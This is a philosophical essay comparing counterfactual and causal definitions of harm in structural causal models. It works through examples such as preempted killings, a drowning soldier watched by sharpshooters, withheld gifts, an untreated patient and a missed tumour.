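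This reply is sound but incomplete. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions. In medicine, the purpose of the study usually determines which question to ask, but the parties to a dispute about harm may want to ask different ones. Alice can ask for the total harm of her robbery, get zero, and point out that her question was well formed, since nothing in the counterfactual definition makes it the wrong one. She can't do this under the causal definition, because one suitable contingency is enough to establish that she caused harm.

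Richens and colleagues also deny that they use paths to make up for the limits of but-for causation. This seems inconsistent with their treatment of the golf clubs, where they close an arrow to correct a case that the comparative account gets wrong. They come close to offering a rule when they suggest finding the intrinsic harm of an act such as robbery by leaving out routes through other agents' actions. The rule identifies the correct arrow to close for Eve and for the backup gunman. It doesn't help with the cannonball, which was already in the air when Batman's heart stopped. No agent's action lies between the heart attack and the death, so the rule leaves every arrow open and the harm is 0.

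The causal definition also leaves the modeller some freedom, since its verdict depends on the variables for what killed Batman in the heart attack case and on a variable for the backup in the backup gunman case. But a critic can object to a model without those variables by pointing out that it omits the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, or that the backup did not fire. When Alice leaves the arrow to Eve open, she omits no fact, so a critic has to argue about which of her robbery's effects ought to count.

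## The drowning soldier and causes that seem harmless

In the preemption cases, the causal definition counts the killer's act as harmful because it holds the backup's inaction fixed, even though the backup would have acted if the killer hadn't. Richens and colleagues agree that such killers and thieves do harm, but they think the same method also attributes harm to people who have done none. Their first example is a soldier who has fallen into a river and is drowning.

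### An officer on the riverbank

The soldier's officer is standing beside the river and has a duty to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot if the officer tries to rescue the soldier, and the second will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead.

Let $R=1$ if the officer attempts a rescue, $S_1=1$ and $S_2=1$ if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and $Y=1$ if the soldier lives. In this notation, the three equations are

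$$s_1 = r, \qquad s_2 = 1-r, \qquad y = r\,(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$$

The soldier lives only if the officer goes in and nobody fires, which the first equation rules out. The actual values are $r=0$, $s_1=0$, $s_2=1$ and $y=0$. Let life have utility 1 and death utility 0, and let the default utility be 1.

To find out whether the officer's inaction caused the death, we set $R$ to 1 and try each contingency in turn:

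| Held at its actual value | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | The soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | dies |
| $S_1=0$ | 0 | 0 | lives |
| $S_2=1$ | 1 | 1 | dies |
| Both | 0 | 1 | dies |

AC2 requires only one case in which the rescue attempt succeeds. The attempt succeeds if the first sharpshooter is held at "did not fire", so the officer's staying on the bank is an actual cause of the soldier's death rather than survival. Death is below the default utility, so H1 and H2 hold and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

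H3 doesn't remove the verdict. With nothing held fixed, an attempt would also have led to death, so H3 holds with equality, as it did for the killer with a backup. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure harm as the utility of the contrasting outcome, capped at the default utility, minus the utility of the actual outcome. For the officer this gives $1-0=1$, the same amount as for the lone poisoner.

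Under the counterfactual definition, the natural default action is to attempt the rescue, because that is the officer's duty. The total harm is 0, because the first sharpshooter would have fired in that case. For the direct harm, we close the arrows from the officer to both sharpshooters, so that $s_1$ stays at 0 and $s_2$ stays at 1. The direct harm is also 0, because the second bullet then kills the soldier during the rescue. If the default is instead to stay on the bank, the harm is trivially 0.

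Three routes lead from the officer to the death (one direct and one through each sharpshooter), so there are eight ways to open and close them. The harm is 1 only when the route through the first sharpshooter is closed and the other two are open. Richens and colleagues grant that someone could ask for this figure, but say that intuitively it isn't the one we are interested in.

They conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their view, the causal definition is too permissive because it accepts any contingency under which the outcome depends on the supposed cause, even one with a rescue that could never have happened. They add that the officer failed to benefit the soldier rather than harming him. That description doesn't quite fit either, since by their own formula an attempt would not have benefited the soldier.

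### What the second sharpshooter did

Lowering the default utility to 0 would be an easy way to avoid concluding that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues object that the second sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier, and that this change would clear him too. They are right that the threshold can't distinguish the two men, because H1 depends only on how the soldier fared, which is the same whichever man's action is being judged.

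But the equations don't support the claim about the sharpshooter. If he hadn't fired, the officer would still have been on the bank, so $r=0$ and $y = 0 \cdot (1-0)(1-0) = 0$. The total harm of the shot is therefore 0, and closing paths can't change that, since the only arrow from $S_2$ runs straight to $Y$. The causal definition gives the same answer, because without the shot the soldier still dies whichever of the other facts, $r=0$ and $s_1=0$, are held fixed.

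The shot is not part of a cause either, unlike each assassin's shot when two fired at once. The officer's inaction and the shot together satisfy AC2, but the inaction satisfies it alone, so the pair fails the minimality condition AC3. Under the causal definition, then, the officer who stood still strictly harmed the soldier in this model, and the man who shot the soldier did not.

The trouble is that the third equation kills every soldier whom nobody rescues, without recording whether he drowned or was shot. The small model of Batman's death had the same defect, and the same remedy works here. (The finer model and its verdicts are not in the papers.) Suppose that both sharpshooters aim at the soldier and never miss. Let $B=1$ if a bullet kills him and $N=1$ if he drowns, with

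$$b = s_1 \vee s_2, \qquad n = (1-r)(1-b), \qquad y = (1-b)(1-n)$$

The soldier now drowns only if nobody rescues him and no bullet has killed him first. In fact $b=1$ and $n=0$.

Because the soldier did not drown, we may hold $N$ at 0. With $N$ held there, the soldier lives if the second sharpshooter does not fire, so the shot is an actual cause of death and a strict harm. The total harm of the shot is still 0, because without it the soldier drowns, but if we close the arrow from the bullet to the drowning, the harm is 1. The shot can now count as a harm under both definitions.

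In the finer model, the officer's inaction is still an actual cause of the death, because with $S_1$ held at 0, an attempt leads to no bullet and no drowning. The total harm is still 0, and a choice of paths can change that only if it removes the effect of the officer's attempt on the first sharpshooter. The example therefore still works after the repair, although the printed version doesn't contain the harm that Richens and colleagues wanted to contrast with the officer's innocence.

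### The officer and the backup gunman

The second sharpshooter is not needed for the objection. In the original equations, $1-s_2$ equals $r$, so the last equation reduces to $y = r(1-s_1)$. Suppose we drop him from the story. The soldier is drowning, the officer stays on the bank, and the one remaining sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had gone in:

$$s_1 = r, \qquad y = r\,(1-s_1)$$

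The killer with a backup had the equations $b=1-a$ and $y=(1-a)(1-b)$. If we write $r$ for $1-a$ and $s_1$ for $b$, the two models are identical. The officer's staying on the bank takes the place of the killer's shot, and the waiting sharpshooter takes the place of the backup. (Neither group points this out.)

The fact that the soldier would have died anyway can't show that the officer caused no harm, because the gunman's victim would have died anyway too. No definition that uses only the equations, the actual values and the utilities can classify the gunman's act as harmful and the officer's as harmless.

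The counterfactual definition has the same problem. In the shorter story, closing the arrow from the officer to the sharpshooter gives a direct harm of 1, just as closing the arrow from Alice to Eve did when Alice robbed Bob of his golf clubs. Richens and colleagues say their definition avoids the problem because the total harm and the direct harm are both 0. But the direct harm is 0 only because the second sharpshooter's bullet stays in the imagined world when the arrows are closed. Without him, anyone who wants to say that Alice did harm and the officer did not has to use the direct harm for Alice and the total harm for the officer.

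Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock call this difficulty the *problem of isomorphism* in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, which adds a notion of normality to causal models. The problem arises when two stories have the same pattern of dependence but people judge their causes differently.

A well-known group of such stories is called *short circuits*. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin who doesn't really want to kill anyone adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. Halpern's definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, even though there would have been no poison without it.

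The officer's case is a short circuit in reverse. His staying on the bank keeps the first sharpshooter from firing, which leaves open a chance of rescue, but it also wastes that chance. The contingency preserves one effect of his inaction (the sharpshooter not firing) while undoing the other. Relabelling the variables turns the equations for the antidote case into those for the shorter river story, with the victim's death in place of the soldier's survival.

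Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, traces the most philosophically interesting failure of such models to a missing distinction between a system's default states and deviations from them. Suppose an investigator of the three stories may hold only default states fixed. The bodyguard then doesn't count as a cause of the survival, because the presence of poison is a deviation. The gunman still counts as a cause of the harm, since a backup who doesn't fire is in his default state. But a sharpshooter who doesn't fire is also in his default state, so the officer counts as a cause of the drowning too. To avoid that result, the rule would also have to say that staying put is a default state and so can't be a cause, but then nobody who let somebody drown would count as a cause of the death.

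### The reply about the spy

Beckers and colleagues respond to the example in the introduction to their 2024 journal version, where they replace it with a simpler one. Two soldiers are waiting for an officer to tell them whether to shoot a potential enemy. One of the soldiers is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so one of the two will kill the victim whatever the officer does. With $G=1$ if the officer gives the order, $L=1$ if the loyal soldier shoots and $P=1$ if the spy does, the equations (which the paper leaves out) are

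$$l = g, \qquad p = 1-g, \qquad y = (1-l)(1-p)$$

If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots and the spy doesn't. If we hold fixed that the spy doesn't shoot, the victim would have lived without the order. If the officer doesn't give the order, the spy shoots and the loyal soldier doesn't. If we hold fixed that the loyal soldier doesn't shoot, the victim would have lived with the order. The officer's choice is therefore an actual cause of the death in both cases. Beckers and colleagues find this verdict unproblematic when he gives the order, but "far less plausible" when he doesn't.

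They mention that appealing to the normative difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one might resolve the case, but they set the matter aside as a problem for theories of causation in general. The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* criticises the counterfactual definition at length without returning to the drowning soldier, so they have not fully answered the example.

The problem comes from the theory of causation, and it also counts against the definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues chose to build on that theory. They count the theory's handling of preemption as an advantage, so they should accept its other consequences too. The spy's case is also harder than the simpler story, because the inaction that looks innocent was the right thing to do, whereas the officer on the riverbank had a duty to act.

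### Contingencies that are normal enough

The most developed way to use such normative differences is to restrict contingencies by how normal they are. Halpern recounts in his survey *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that an earlier definition of causation let modellers dismiss some contingencies as unreasonable or too far-fetched. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he had argued that this was inadequate because no list of far-fetched contingencies drawn up independently of what actually happened could solve the problem. He proposed comparing worlds instead, and considering only contingencies that are more normal than the actual world.

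In later work, he and Hitchcock rank possible worlds by normality and allow two worlds to be incomparable. The *witness* for a causal claim is the world that results from changing the act while holding the contingency fixed. A witness doesn't count if it is less normal than the actual world or can't be compared with it.

This handles the spy case. When the officer gives no order, the witness is a world in which he orders a killing and his loyal soldier disobeys. That world isn't clearly more normal than one with no order and a disobedient spy, so it is reasonable to exclude the witness. When he gives the order, the witness is a world in which nobody orders a shooting and nobody shoots, which seems normal enough.

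The same test applies to the river case. The witness is a world in which the officer does his duty, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. In the actual world, the officer neglects his duty and a sharpshooter kills the drowning soldier. If normality means doing what one ought to do, the witness is more normal, and the officer still counts as a cause of the death under the restriction. Psychological research supports the same verdict. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* cites a finding by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people who imagine an event undone tend to change the exceptional steps rather than the routine ones, and an officer abandoning his soldier is presumably exceptional.

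One could try to exclude the witness because an enemy sharpshooter who watches a rescue and holds his fire is behaving abnormally, which breaks the equation $s_1=r$. But the witness for the backup gunman also breaks an equation, since neither gunman fires in it, so the same reasoning would acquit the gunman along with the officer.

*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) raises a more general version of this worry. If a normal world must satisfy the equations, every test for causation has a problem, because setting a variable overrides its equation. The paper gives an example in which an obvious cause does not count as one. It suggests intervening first and then judging normality, while also considering how normal the candidate cause's absence would have been. This last factor explains why we blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen. It does not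 help the officer, because the alternative to his inaction was to attempt a rescue, as his duty required.

Whether an appeal to normality stops the officer from counting as a cause therefore depends on the ordering that the modeller picks. Halpern and Hitchcock intend this flexibility, since it lets people who agree about the equations disagree about the causes. But it also lets modellers tailor the result, which is the complaint Beckers and colleagues make about a free choice of paths. AC1 to AC3 contain no such ordering, so anyone who wants one has to amend the causal definition. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises the arguments for adding an ordering to causal models.

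### Changing the definition of causation, or accepting the verdict

Another option is to replace Halpern's 2015 definition. Under the older definition of Halpern and Pearl, the officer still counts as a cause of the soldier's death, because that definition permits the same contingency. The second sharpshooter also counts as a cause, even in the original model, because the definition lets us consider a case where the officer went in and the first sharpshooter held his fire. In that case, the second shot determines whether the soldier lives.

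*Causation, Production, and Dependence* goes further and builds the distinction between defaults and deviations into its models, which specify which values are "default, normal, or inertial" alongside the variables and equations. These terms don't always pick out the same value. Standing still is inertial, but it isn't morally normal for an officer when a soldier is drowning. A modeller who wants an intuitive verdict still has to decide which of the two matters.

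Beckers and colleagues could also accept that the officer harmed the soldier. They hold that harm is morally neutral, so the verdict wouldn't imply that the officer was to blame, and he might be blameless if he knew about the sharpshooters. The verdict is also less strange than it first appears. In the original story, the second sharpshooter fires because the officer stays on the bank, so the officer's choice determines which enemy kills the soldier.

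But the verdict is harder to accept than this suggests. Under the causal definition, the officer also harms the soldier in the shorter story, where nobody fires and the soldier just drowns, and for the same reason. The equations don't represent the officer's duty, so if a passer-by with no duty were on the bank instead, the passer-by would also count as harming the soldier, given the same default utility.

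## Withheld gifts, withheld rescue and withheld treatment

Most people would say the passer-by on the riverbank failed to benefit the soldier, which may be bad, but did not harm him. The distinction matters because we usually think our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them. We would blame someone for breaking a stranger's arm but not for declining to pay for a stranger's holiday. The counterfactual comparative account tends not to capture this difference, because it tests only whether the person would have been better off without the event.

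### Keeping the clubs

In Bradley's version of the golf clubs story, Batman buys a set for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep it. The comparative account counts Batman's keeping the clubs as a harm to Robin, but Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Defenders of the account reply that it doesn't turn every missing benefit into a harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, imagines that Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides not to. Without that decision, Batman might have remained undecided or never thought of the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, accept this reasoning for a man who considers giving Jimmy a \$50 bill for no particular reason, but point out that it works only if there are no "negative" events, such as Jimmy's not receiving the \$50. If there are, the account implies that people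 are harmed whenever they get no benefit, and nearly always when they do get one, since someone who receives \$50 also fails to receive \$1,000.

A causal model makes this reply harder to use. Let $A=1$ if Batman gives Robin the clubs and $Y=1$ if Robin has them, so that

$$y = a$$

In the actual case, $a=0$ and $y=0$. The values $A=0$ and $A=1$ have the same status in the model, and setting $A$ to 1 means that Batman hands over the clubs, however unlikely he was to do so. If an act harms someone whenever some alternative would have been better for them, then withholding any gift that the modeller lists is a harm. The difference between acting and refraining can't be used to exclude these cases either. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage of their approach that the absence of an action can be a cause, since someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't may well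 do harm.

Both groups therefore use their defaults to reach the verdict they want. Robin's utility equals $y$. Under the counterfactual definition, the natural default action is to keep the clubs, $\bar a = 0$. The imagined outcome is then the same as the actual one, so the harm is $\max\{0-0,\,0\}=0$.

Under the causal definition, keeping the clubs is a but-for cause of Robin's not having them, and having them would have been better, so H2 holds. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to $d=0$, the utility of having no clubs. H1 then fails, because Robin's actual utility isn't below 0. They think this default is reasonable because nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to expect clubs.

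The defaults also handle a case that is even more awkward for the comparative account. In this case, from Carlson and colleagues, Batman has bought two sets of clubs, one excellent and one slightly less good, and he gives Robin the less good set. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the excellent one. The comparative account implies that this present harmed Robin. Suppose, for illustration, that the utilities are 0 for no clubs, 0.8 for the less good set and 1 for the excellent one. With a default action of giving nothing, the harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.8. Under the causal definition with a default utility of 0, there is no harm either.

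### Customers, caddies and waiters

The verdict reverses when Richens and colleagues make the giver a clerk in a golf shop and have the recipient pay for the clubs in advance. The equation is still $y=a$, and the clerk still hands nothing over, but the default action is now to hand over the clubs, $\bar a=1$. Under that default the customer would certainly have had them, so the harm is $1 \cdot \max\{1-0,\,0\}=1$.

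Beckers and colleagues make Batman a professional golfer and Robin his reliable caddy of many years. Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs at the start of every past season, but this year he doesn't. The default is now plausibly that Robin receives a set. With $d=1$, H1 and H2 both hold, so Batman has harmed Robin.

Their other example is a diner who considers leaving a tip but keeps the money. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, so the default utility is that of receiving a tip, and the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where waiters don't expect a tip, the default is lower and the diner does no harm. The equations and utilities can be the same in both cases.

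Each definition can give all of these verdicts, since a modeller can translate a default action of handing over the clubs into a default utility of having them, and vice versa. Beckers and colleagues call it a feature of their account that the verdict depends on the default, and note that Richens and colleagues make the same point about theirs. Richens and colleagues call the freedom to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault".

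In 2024, however, Beckers and colleagues objected that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one, and that Richens and colleagues give no systematic account of which actions may. They also noted that Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, yet say that the question's context implies which comparison to make, which suggests that the context determines the default.

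The first of these complaints applies to both sides. In the same paper, Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default utility because, they say, many factors can bear on a good choice. But they have to choose less often, since the default utility is part of their model, along with the equations, and one choice applies to every act in the story. Under the counterfactual definition, the questioner can choose a new default action for each act.

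### An untreated patient and a missed tumour

A medical case has the same structure with higher stakes. Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Clinical guidelines require doctors to give a drug that cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A doctor neglects to treat a patient, and the patient dies.

The default action here is to give the drug. Since the patient died without treatment, we know that this was one of the patients who can't survive the disease unaided. The drug would have cured such a patient with probability 0.6, so the harm is

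$$0.6 \cdot (1-0) + 0.4 \cdot 0 = 0.6$$

Before anyone knows the outcome, the expected harm of not treating is $0.5 \cdot 0.6 = 0.3$, which is also the difference between the survival rates with and without the drug (0.8 and 0.5). (Richens and colleagues say only that the harm is above zero, but the figures follow from their model.)

In a companion example, the person who doesn't treat the patient is a passing bystander with no duty of care. The equations are the same, but the default action is now to leave the patient untreated, so the harm is 0 and the bystander only failed to benefit the patient. Richens and colleagues add that such a failure may still be morally reprehensible.

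The causal definition requires one background state at a time, so suppose that the drug would have saved this patient. With a default utility of 1, the doctor harmed the patient. A modeller who wants to acquit the bystander can write a second model with a default utility of 0. But Beckers and colleagues remark elsewhere that the default utility for a patient, "as for all people, is to be alive and healthy". With that default, the bystander harmed the patient too. (They don't apply this rule everywhere, since they also think it defensible to set the default for a drowning woman at the utility of drowning.)

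Their own medical example is an automated system that reads brain scans and decides whether to recommend surgery. It is more accurate than human readers overall, but it sometimes overlooks an operable tumour. A patient with such a tumour dies, and the family and the hospital disagree about whether the patient suffered harm. Both accept that the patient would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. But the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, and that one should compare the death only with outcomes possible under that policy.

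Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility. The family sets it at the utility of being alive, and the hospital presumably sets it lower. But if the hospital sets it at the utility of being dead, it must accept the implausible conclusion that nobody could have harmed this patient by killing them, even a surgeon who operated drunk. The hospital's argument also seems to be about which alternatives count rather than where to set the default utility. It could accept the family's default utility and leave the human reader off the list of alternatives. If the system would have missed the tumour in any case, nothing on the list leads to a better outcome, and H2 fails.

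Under the counterfactual definition, the two sides disagree about the default policy, which is closer to how they describe the dispute. The harm is 0 if the default is to use the system, but if the default is a human reader, it is the probability that the human would have caught the tumour and surgery would have saved the patient.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have operable tumours and that surgery saves everyone whose tumour is detected. Human readers would miss 20 of the tumours and the system misses 10, including 4 that both would miss. Compared with human readers, the system harms 6 patients and benefits 16. The difference of 10 is the number of additional survivors, as the theorem about harm and benefit requires. The family may therefore be right that their relative was one of the 6, even though the hospital is right that the policy saves lives.

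### One threshold for two people

In all these stories, only one person's conduct was in question, so a modeller could choose a default to suit that person. Richens and colleagues added a thief to the golf clubs example and found a case where this doesn't work.

Alice can give Bob her clubs but has no obligation to. Unknown to her, Eve plans to rob Bob, and would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Alice keeps her clubs and Eve robs him. With $A=1$ if Alice gives him the clubs and $E=1$ if Eve robs him, the equation for Eve is

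$$e = 1-a$$

Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him and he has no clubs, 0.5 if she leaves him alone and he has no clubs, and 1 if she leaves him alone and he has the clubs. (These figures are illustrative. The ranking that Richens and colleagues print lists one outcome twice, but this is clearly the order they mean.)

The natural default utility is 0.5, the utility of an ordinary day with neither a present nor a robbery. Bob's actual utility of 0 is below that. If Eve hadn't robbed him, he would have had 0.5, so Eve harmed him. If Alice had given him the clubs, he would have had 1, so Alice also strictly harmed him, with nothing held fixed. Both count as harming Bob under any default above 0, and neither does if the default is lowered to 0.

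By the measure in *Quantifying Harm*, Alice harmed Bob as much by keeping her own golf clubs as Eve did by robbing him. Eve's harm is $0.5-0$. Alice's is the same because the contrasting outcome, though worth 1, is capped at the default utility of 0.5.

The counterfactual definition distinguishes the two cases. The default for Alice is to keep her clubs, which she did, so she causes a harm of 0. The default for Eve is not to rob anyone, so she causes a harm of 0.5.

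One might suspect that this depends on the peculiar way in which golf clubs deter thieves. But the problem also arises if the doctor and the bystander from the previous examples are in the same room. (Neither group discusses this case.) A patient will die without a drug, either of them could give it, one dose is enough, and neither gives it. Let $T=1$ if the doctor gives the drug, $B=1$ if the bystander does, and $Y=1$ if the patient lives:

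$$y = t \vee b$$

Neither the doctor nor the bystander gave the drug, and the patient died ($t=b=0$ and $y=0$). If either had given it, the patient would have lived, so each omission is a but-for cause of the death. H2 and H3 hold for both people, and H1 depends only on how the patient fared. Both people strictly harmed the patient if the default utility is 1, and neither did if it is 0.

If the doctor's default action is to treat and the bystander's is to do nothing, the doctor's harm is 1 and the bystander's is 0, as most people would expect. The gap between the definitions grows with the size of the crowd. If thirty people in the waiting room were carrying the drug and knew how to use it, all thirty harmed the patient under the causal definition, along with the doctor.

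The definitions disagree here because some use a default utility for the victim and others use a default action for the agent. Causation isn't the source of the disagreement, since these cases involve no backup, contingency or path to close, and even the simplest but-for test identifies everyone as a cause.

### Accepting the verdict

Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harmed Bob. They say that causing someone not to have golf clubs is very different from causing someone to be robbed, and that their definition reflects this because the default utility is the same in both stories but only the robbery takes the victim below it. They add that Alice isn't to blame, since harm is morally neutral. They also argue that Alice's obligations are the same whether or not Eve is waiting, so if obligations fix the default action, Richens and colleagues must say that she merely failed to benefit Bob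 even when she caused the robbery.

Richens and colleagues do say that, and it doesn't seem like much of a problem. But Hanna uses the Joker from Bradley's story to give a better argument for the kind of verdict that Beckers and colleagues defend. According to Hanna, the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, just as someone who steals the medicine you are bringing to a dying woman harms her. The Joker affected Robin only by changing Batman's mind, and that change of mind had the same effect on Robin as the Joker's persuasion. So if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too.

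In a model of this story, the Joker speaks up ($j=1$), Batman keeps the clubs ($a=1-j=0$) and Robin goes without ($y=a=0$). Under the causal definition, either both the Joker and Batman harmed Robin or neither did, because both caused the same outcome and there is one threshold for it. Under the counterfactual definition, whoever applies it can take silence as the Joker's default and keeping the clubs as Batman's, and then only the Joker did harm. Hanna would regard this as a mistake, because whether an event is harmful depends on its effect on the victim. On this view, people who see a difference between the Joker and Batman are probably *moralising* harm, that is, calling acts harmful because they think them wrong or badly motivated. Bradley makes the similar point that a boulder that falls on someone does the same harm whether or not anybody pushed it.

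This view is respectable, and it would justify saying that all thirty people in the waiting room harmed the patient. But Beckers and colleagues can't fully adopt it. If only the effect on Robin matters, then Batman harmed him a little by keeping the clubs, as Hanna concludes. Beckers and colleagues deny this, arguing that Robin wasn't entitled to expect any clubs. An appeal to entitlement is hard to reconcile with the claim that harm is morally neutral.

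Neil Feit tries to make such verdicts easier to accept in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), arguing that the troublesome cases are cases of harm, which he calls preventive harm. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) replies that his defence doesn't reconcile the comparative account with standard views about how much harm matters morally.

Justin Klocksiem makes a more cautious concession in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022). He separates whether there is harm from who is responsible for it. On his view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't do harm to him, because Batman played only a passive part and violated no obligation. Carlson and colleagues object that anyone who does something that is a harm to Robin thereby does harm to Robin, just as anyone who performs a kick thereby kicks.

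Beckers and colleagues avoid that objection because they say that Alice harmed Bob and deny only that she is to blame. But Carlson and colleagues also suspect that many people would still reject the claim that Batman's decision harmed Robin, even if they were sure that Batman himself did no harm. The waiting room case is probably similar, in that people who hear that the bystanders are blameless may still deny that the bystanders harmed anyone.

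### Letting the default vary

Beckers and colleagues could instead give up the single threshold. They say in a footnote that the default utility should be a function of the context, and that they use one number only for simplicity. But in their framework, a context is an assignment of values to the background facts. The doctor and the bystander are in the same context, as are Alice and Eve, so this function would still give both members of each pair the same default.

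The default would have to vary with the act under judgement. An obvious proposal is to set it, for each act, at the utility of whatever the default action would have led to:

$$d_a = U(Y_{\bar a})$$

This works for both pairs. If the bystander takes the default action, the patient dies, so the bystander's threshold is 0 and H1 fails. The doctor's threshold is 1. Alice's threshold is 0 because Eve robs Bob if Alice keeps her clubs. Eve's threshold is 0.5.

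The proposal also turns the causal definition into the counterfactual one. H1 now requires that $U(y) < U(Y_{\bar a})$, which means that the default action would have led to a better outcome. H2 and H3 then hold as well, with the default action as the alternative and an empty contingency. If the background state is fixed and utility depends only on the outcome, an act therefore harms someone under the amended definition exactly when its total harm is above zero. Contingencies no longer affect the verdict, so the definition fails on the cases they were meant to handle. If the killer with a backup had not fired, the backup would have shot the victim, so the killer's threshold is 0 and he did no harm under the amended definition.

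A more promising version would set the threshold at the level of well-being that the victim can claim from the agent in that respect. Everyone has a claim against everyone else not to be shot, so the killer's threshold is 1 whether or not he has a backup. The patient can claim treatment from the doctor but not from the bystander, so the threshold is 1 for the doctor and 0 for the bystander. This version would also imply that the officer does harm but the passer-by on the riverbank does not. The threshold has to be set for each act rather than each person, since a bystander who smothers the patient does harm him.

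This amendment gives the expected verdict in every case of withholding considered so far, and it keeps the contingencies. But to apply it, a modeller needs a list of who owes what to whom.

### What the default brings with it

The equation for the original golf clubs case was $y=a$. Suppose instead that Robin already owns the clubs, and let $A=1$ if Batman leaves them alone and $A=0$ if he steals them. The equation is still $y=a$, and the actual values are still $a=0$ and $y=0$, so the theft and the withheld present have the same model. If the theft is a harm and the withheld present isn't, the difference comes entirely from the default, because the equations imply only that Robin would have had the clubs if Batman had acted otherwise.

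Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of default in the golf clubs problem relies on the judgement that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob the clubs, while the clerk in the shop does. But their default isn't always what the agent ought to do. When a doctor follows the guidelines and the recommended drug kills an allergic patient, Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with giving no treatment, not with following the guidelines.

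Neither "do your duty" nor "do nothing" works as the default in all of their medical examples. If the default were always to do one's duty, the doctor who followed the guidelines would have done no harm, and if it were always to do nothing, the same would be true of the doctor who neglected the patient. A combined rule, which neither group proposes, would count an act as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than *either* inaction or duty would have. This rule fits both doctors, the bystander, the clerk and Batman. It doesn't settle the case of the missed tumour, because the family and the hospital disagree about whether the duty was to detect the tumour or to use the most accurate reader available.

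Default utilities don't avoid the issue either. Beckers and colleagues prefer a baseline for outcomes partly because forest fires, which have no obligations, also cause harm. Their examples rely on custom as well as entitlement: the caddy has received clubs every season, and American waiters nearly always get tips. But custom and entitlement can conflict. For example, a restaurant owner may have always pocketed the tips that customers leave for the staff. He does the waiters no harm by taking tonight's tips if the default is what usually happens, but he does harm them if it is what they are entitled to. Most people would choose the second default because they already think he is wronging his staff.

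Once someone has supplied the default, the formalism gives a figure of 0.6 for the untreated patient, which accounts for the chance that the drug would have failed. It also shows that no single default utility can imply both that Eve caused harm and that Alice did not, which isn't obvious from the story. But it can't explain why withholding a drug is a harm when a doctor does it and not when a bystander does.

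This matters most to anyone who hopes to derive duties from facts about harm, as Mill did when he made preventing harm the test for restricting liberty. Suppose a legislature accepts Mill's test and wants to know whether it may punish bystanders who let people die. Under the counterfactual definition, the answer depends on whether the default action is to help. If the legislators choose the default by asking whether bystanders have a duty to help, they must answer that question before they can use the definition.

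## Lesser harms that prevent greater ones

Sometimes an act that is clearly bad for someone spares them something worse. The philosopher Erik Carlson describes a punch that prevents a heavier blow from a baseball bat. The comparative account implies that the punch was a benefit, because without it the victim would have been injured worse. Many people would find that plainly false and say that the punch was a harm. But in other cases with the same structure, most people seem to favor the opposite verdict.

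### A thief and a marksman

Richens and colleagues compare two such cases. In the first, Bob is in a marketplace with two dollars. He is being followed by Alice, a thief, and Eve, a better thief who would take both dollars. Alice notices Eve first and steals one dollar. Eve can't rob someone who has just been robbed (he might call the police, for instance), so Bob keeps the other dollar.

In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, and has a clear shot at Bob but not at Eve. Alice kills Bob painlessly before the torture starts.

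Let $E=1$ if Eve is there, $A=1$ if Alice robs or shoots Bob, and $T=1$ if Eve carries out her own plan. Let $Y$ be 2 if Bob keeps both dollars or survives, 1 if he keeps one dollar or dies painlessly, and 0 if he loses both dollars or dies by torture. The same equations fit both stories:

$$a = e, \qquad t = e(1-a), \qquad y = a + 2(1-a)(1-t)$$

(The original model also has a variable for whether Alice's act succeeds, but the act always does.) The actual values are $e=1$, $a=1$, $t=0$ and $y=1$, and Bob's utility is $y$.

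We take the default action to be leaving Bob alone, $A=0$. If we set $A$ to 0, Eve goes ahead, so $t=1$ and $y=0$. The total harm is $\max\{0-1,\,0\}=0$, and Alice's act brings a benefit of 1. If we set $A$ to 0 but block its effect on $T$, Eve still behaves as though Alice had acted, so $t=0$ and $y=2$. The direct harm is $2-1=1$.

These figures hold for both the robbery and the shooting, but Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed Bob and the marksman did not. They take the verdict on the marksman from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg in *Causal Accounts of Harming* (2022). To get both verdicts, they use the direct harm for the thief and the total harm for the marksman.

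Their reason in the thief's case is that Alice made Bob lose a dollar, whatever else she prevented. But the marksman fired to stop the torture, so a calculation that ignores the effect on Eve misses the purpose of the shot. Richens and colleagues accept that shooting someone is arguably harmful in itself, and that the direct harm of 1 measures this, but say it isn't the "morally relevant harm" here. They conclude that no single formula will suit every case.

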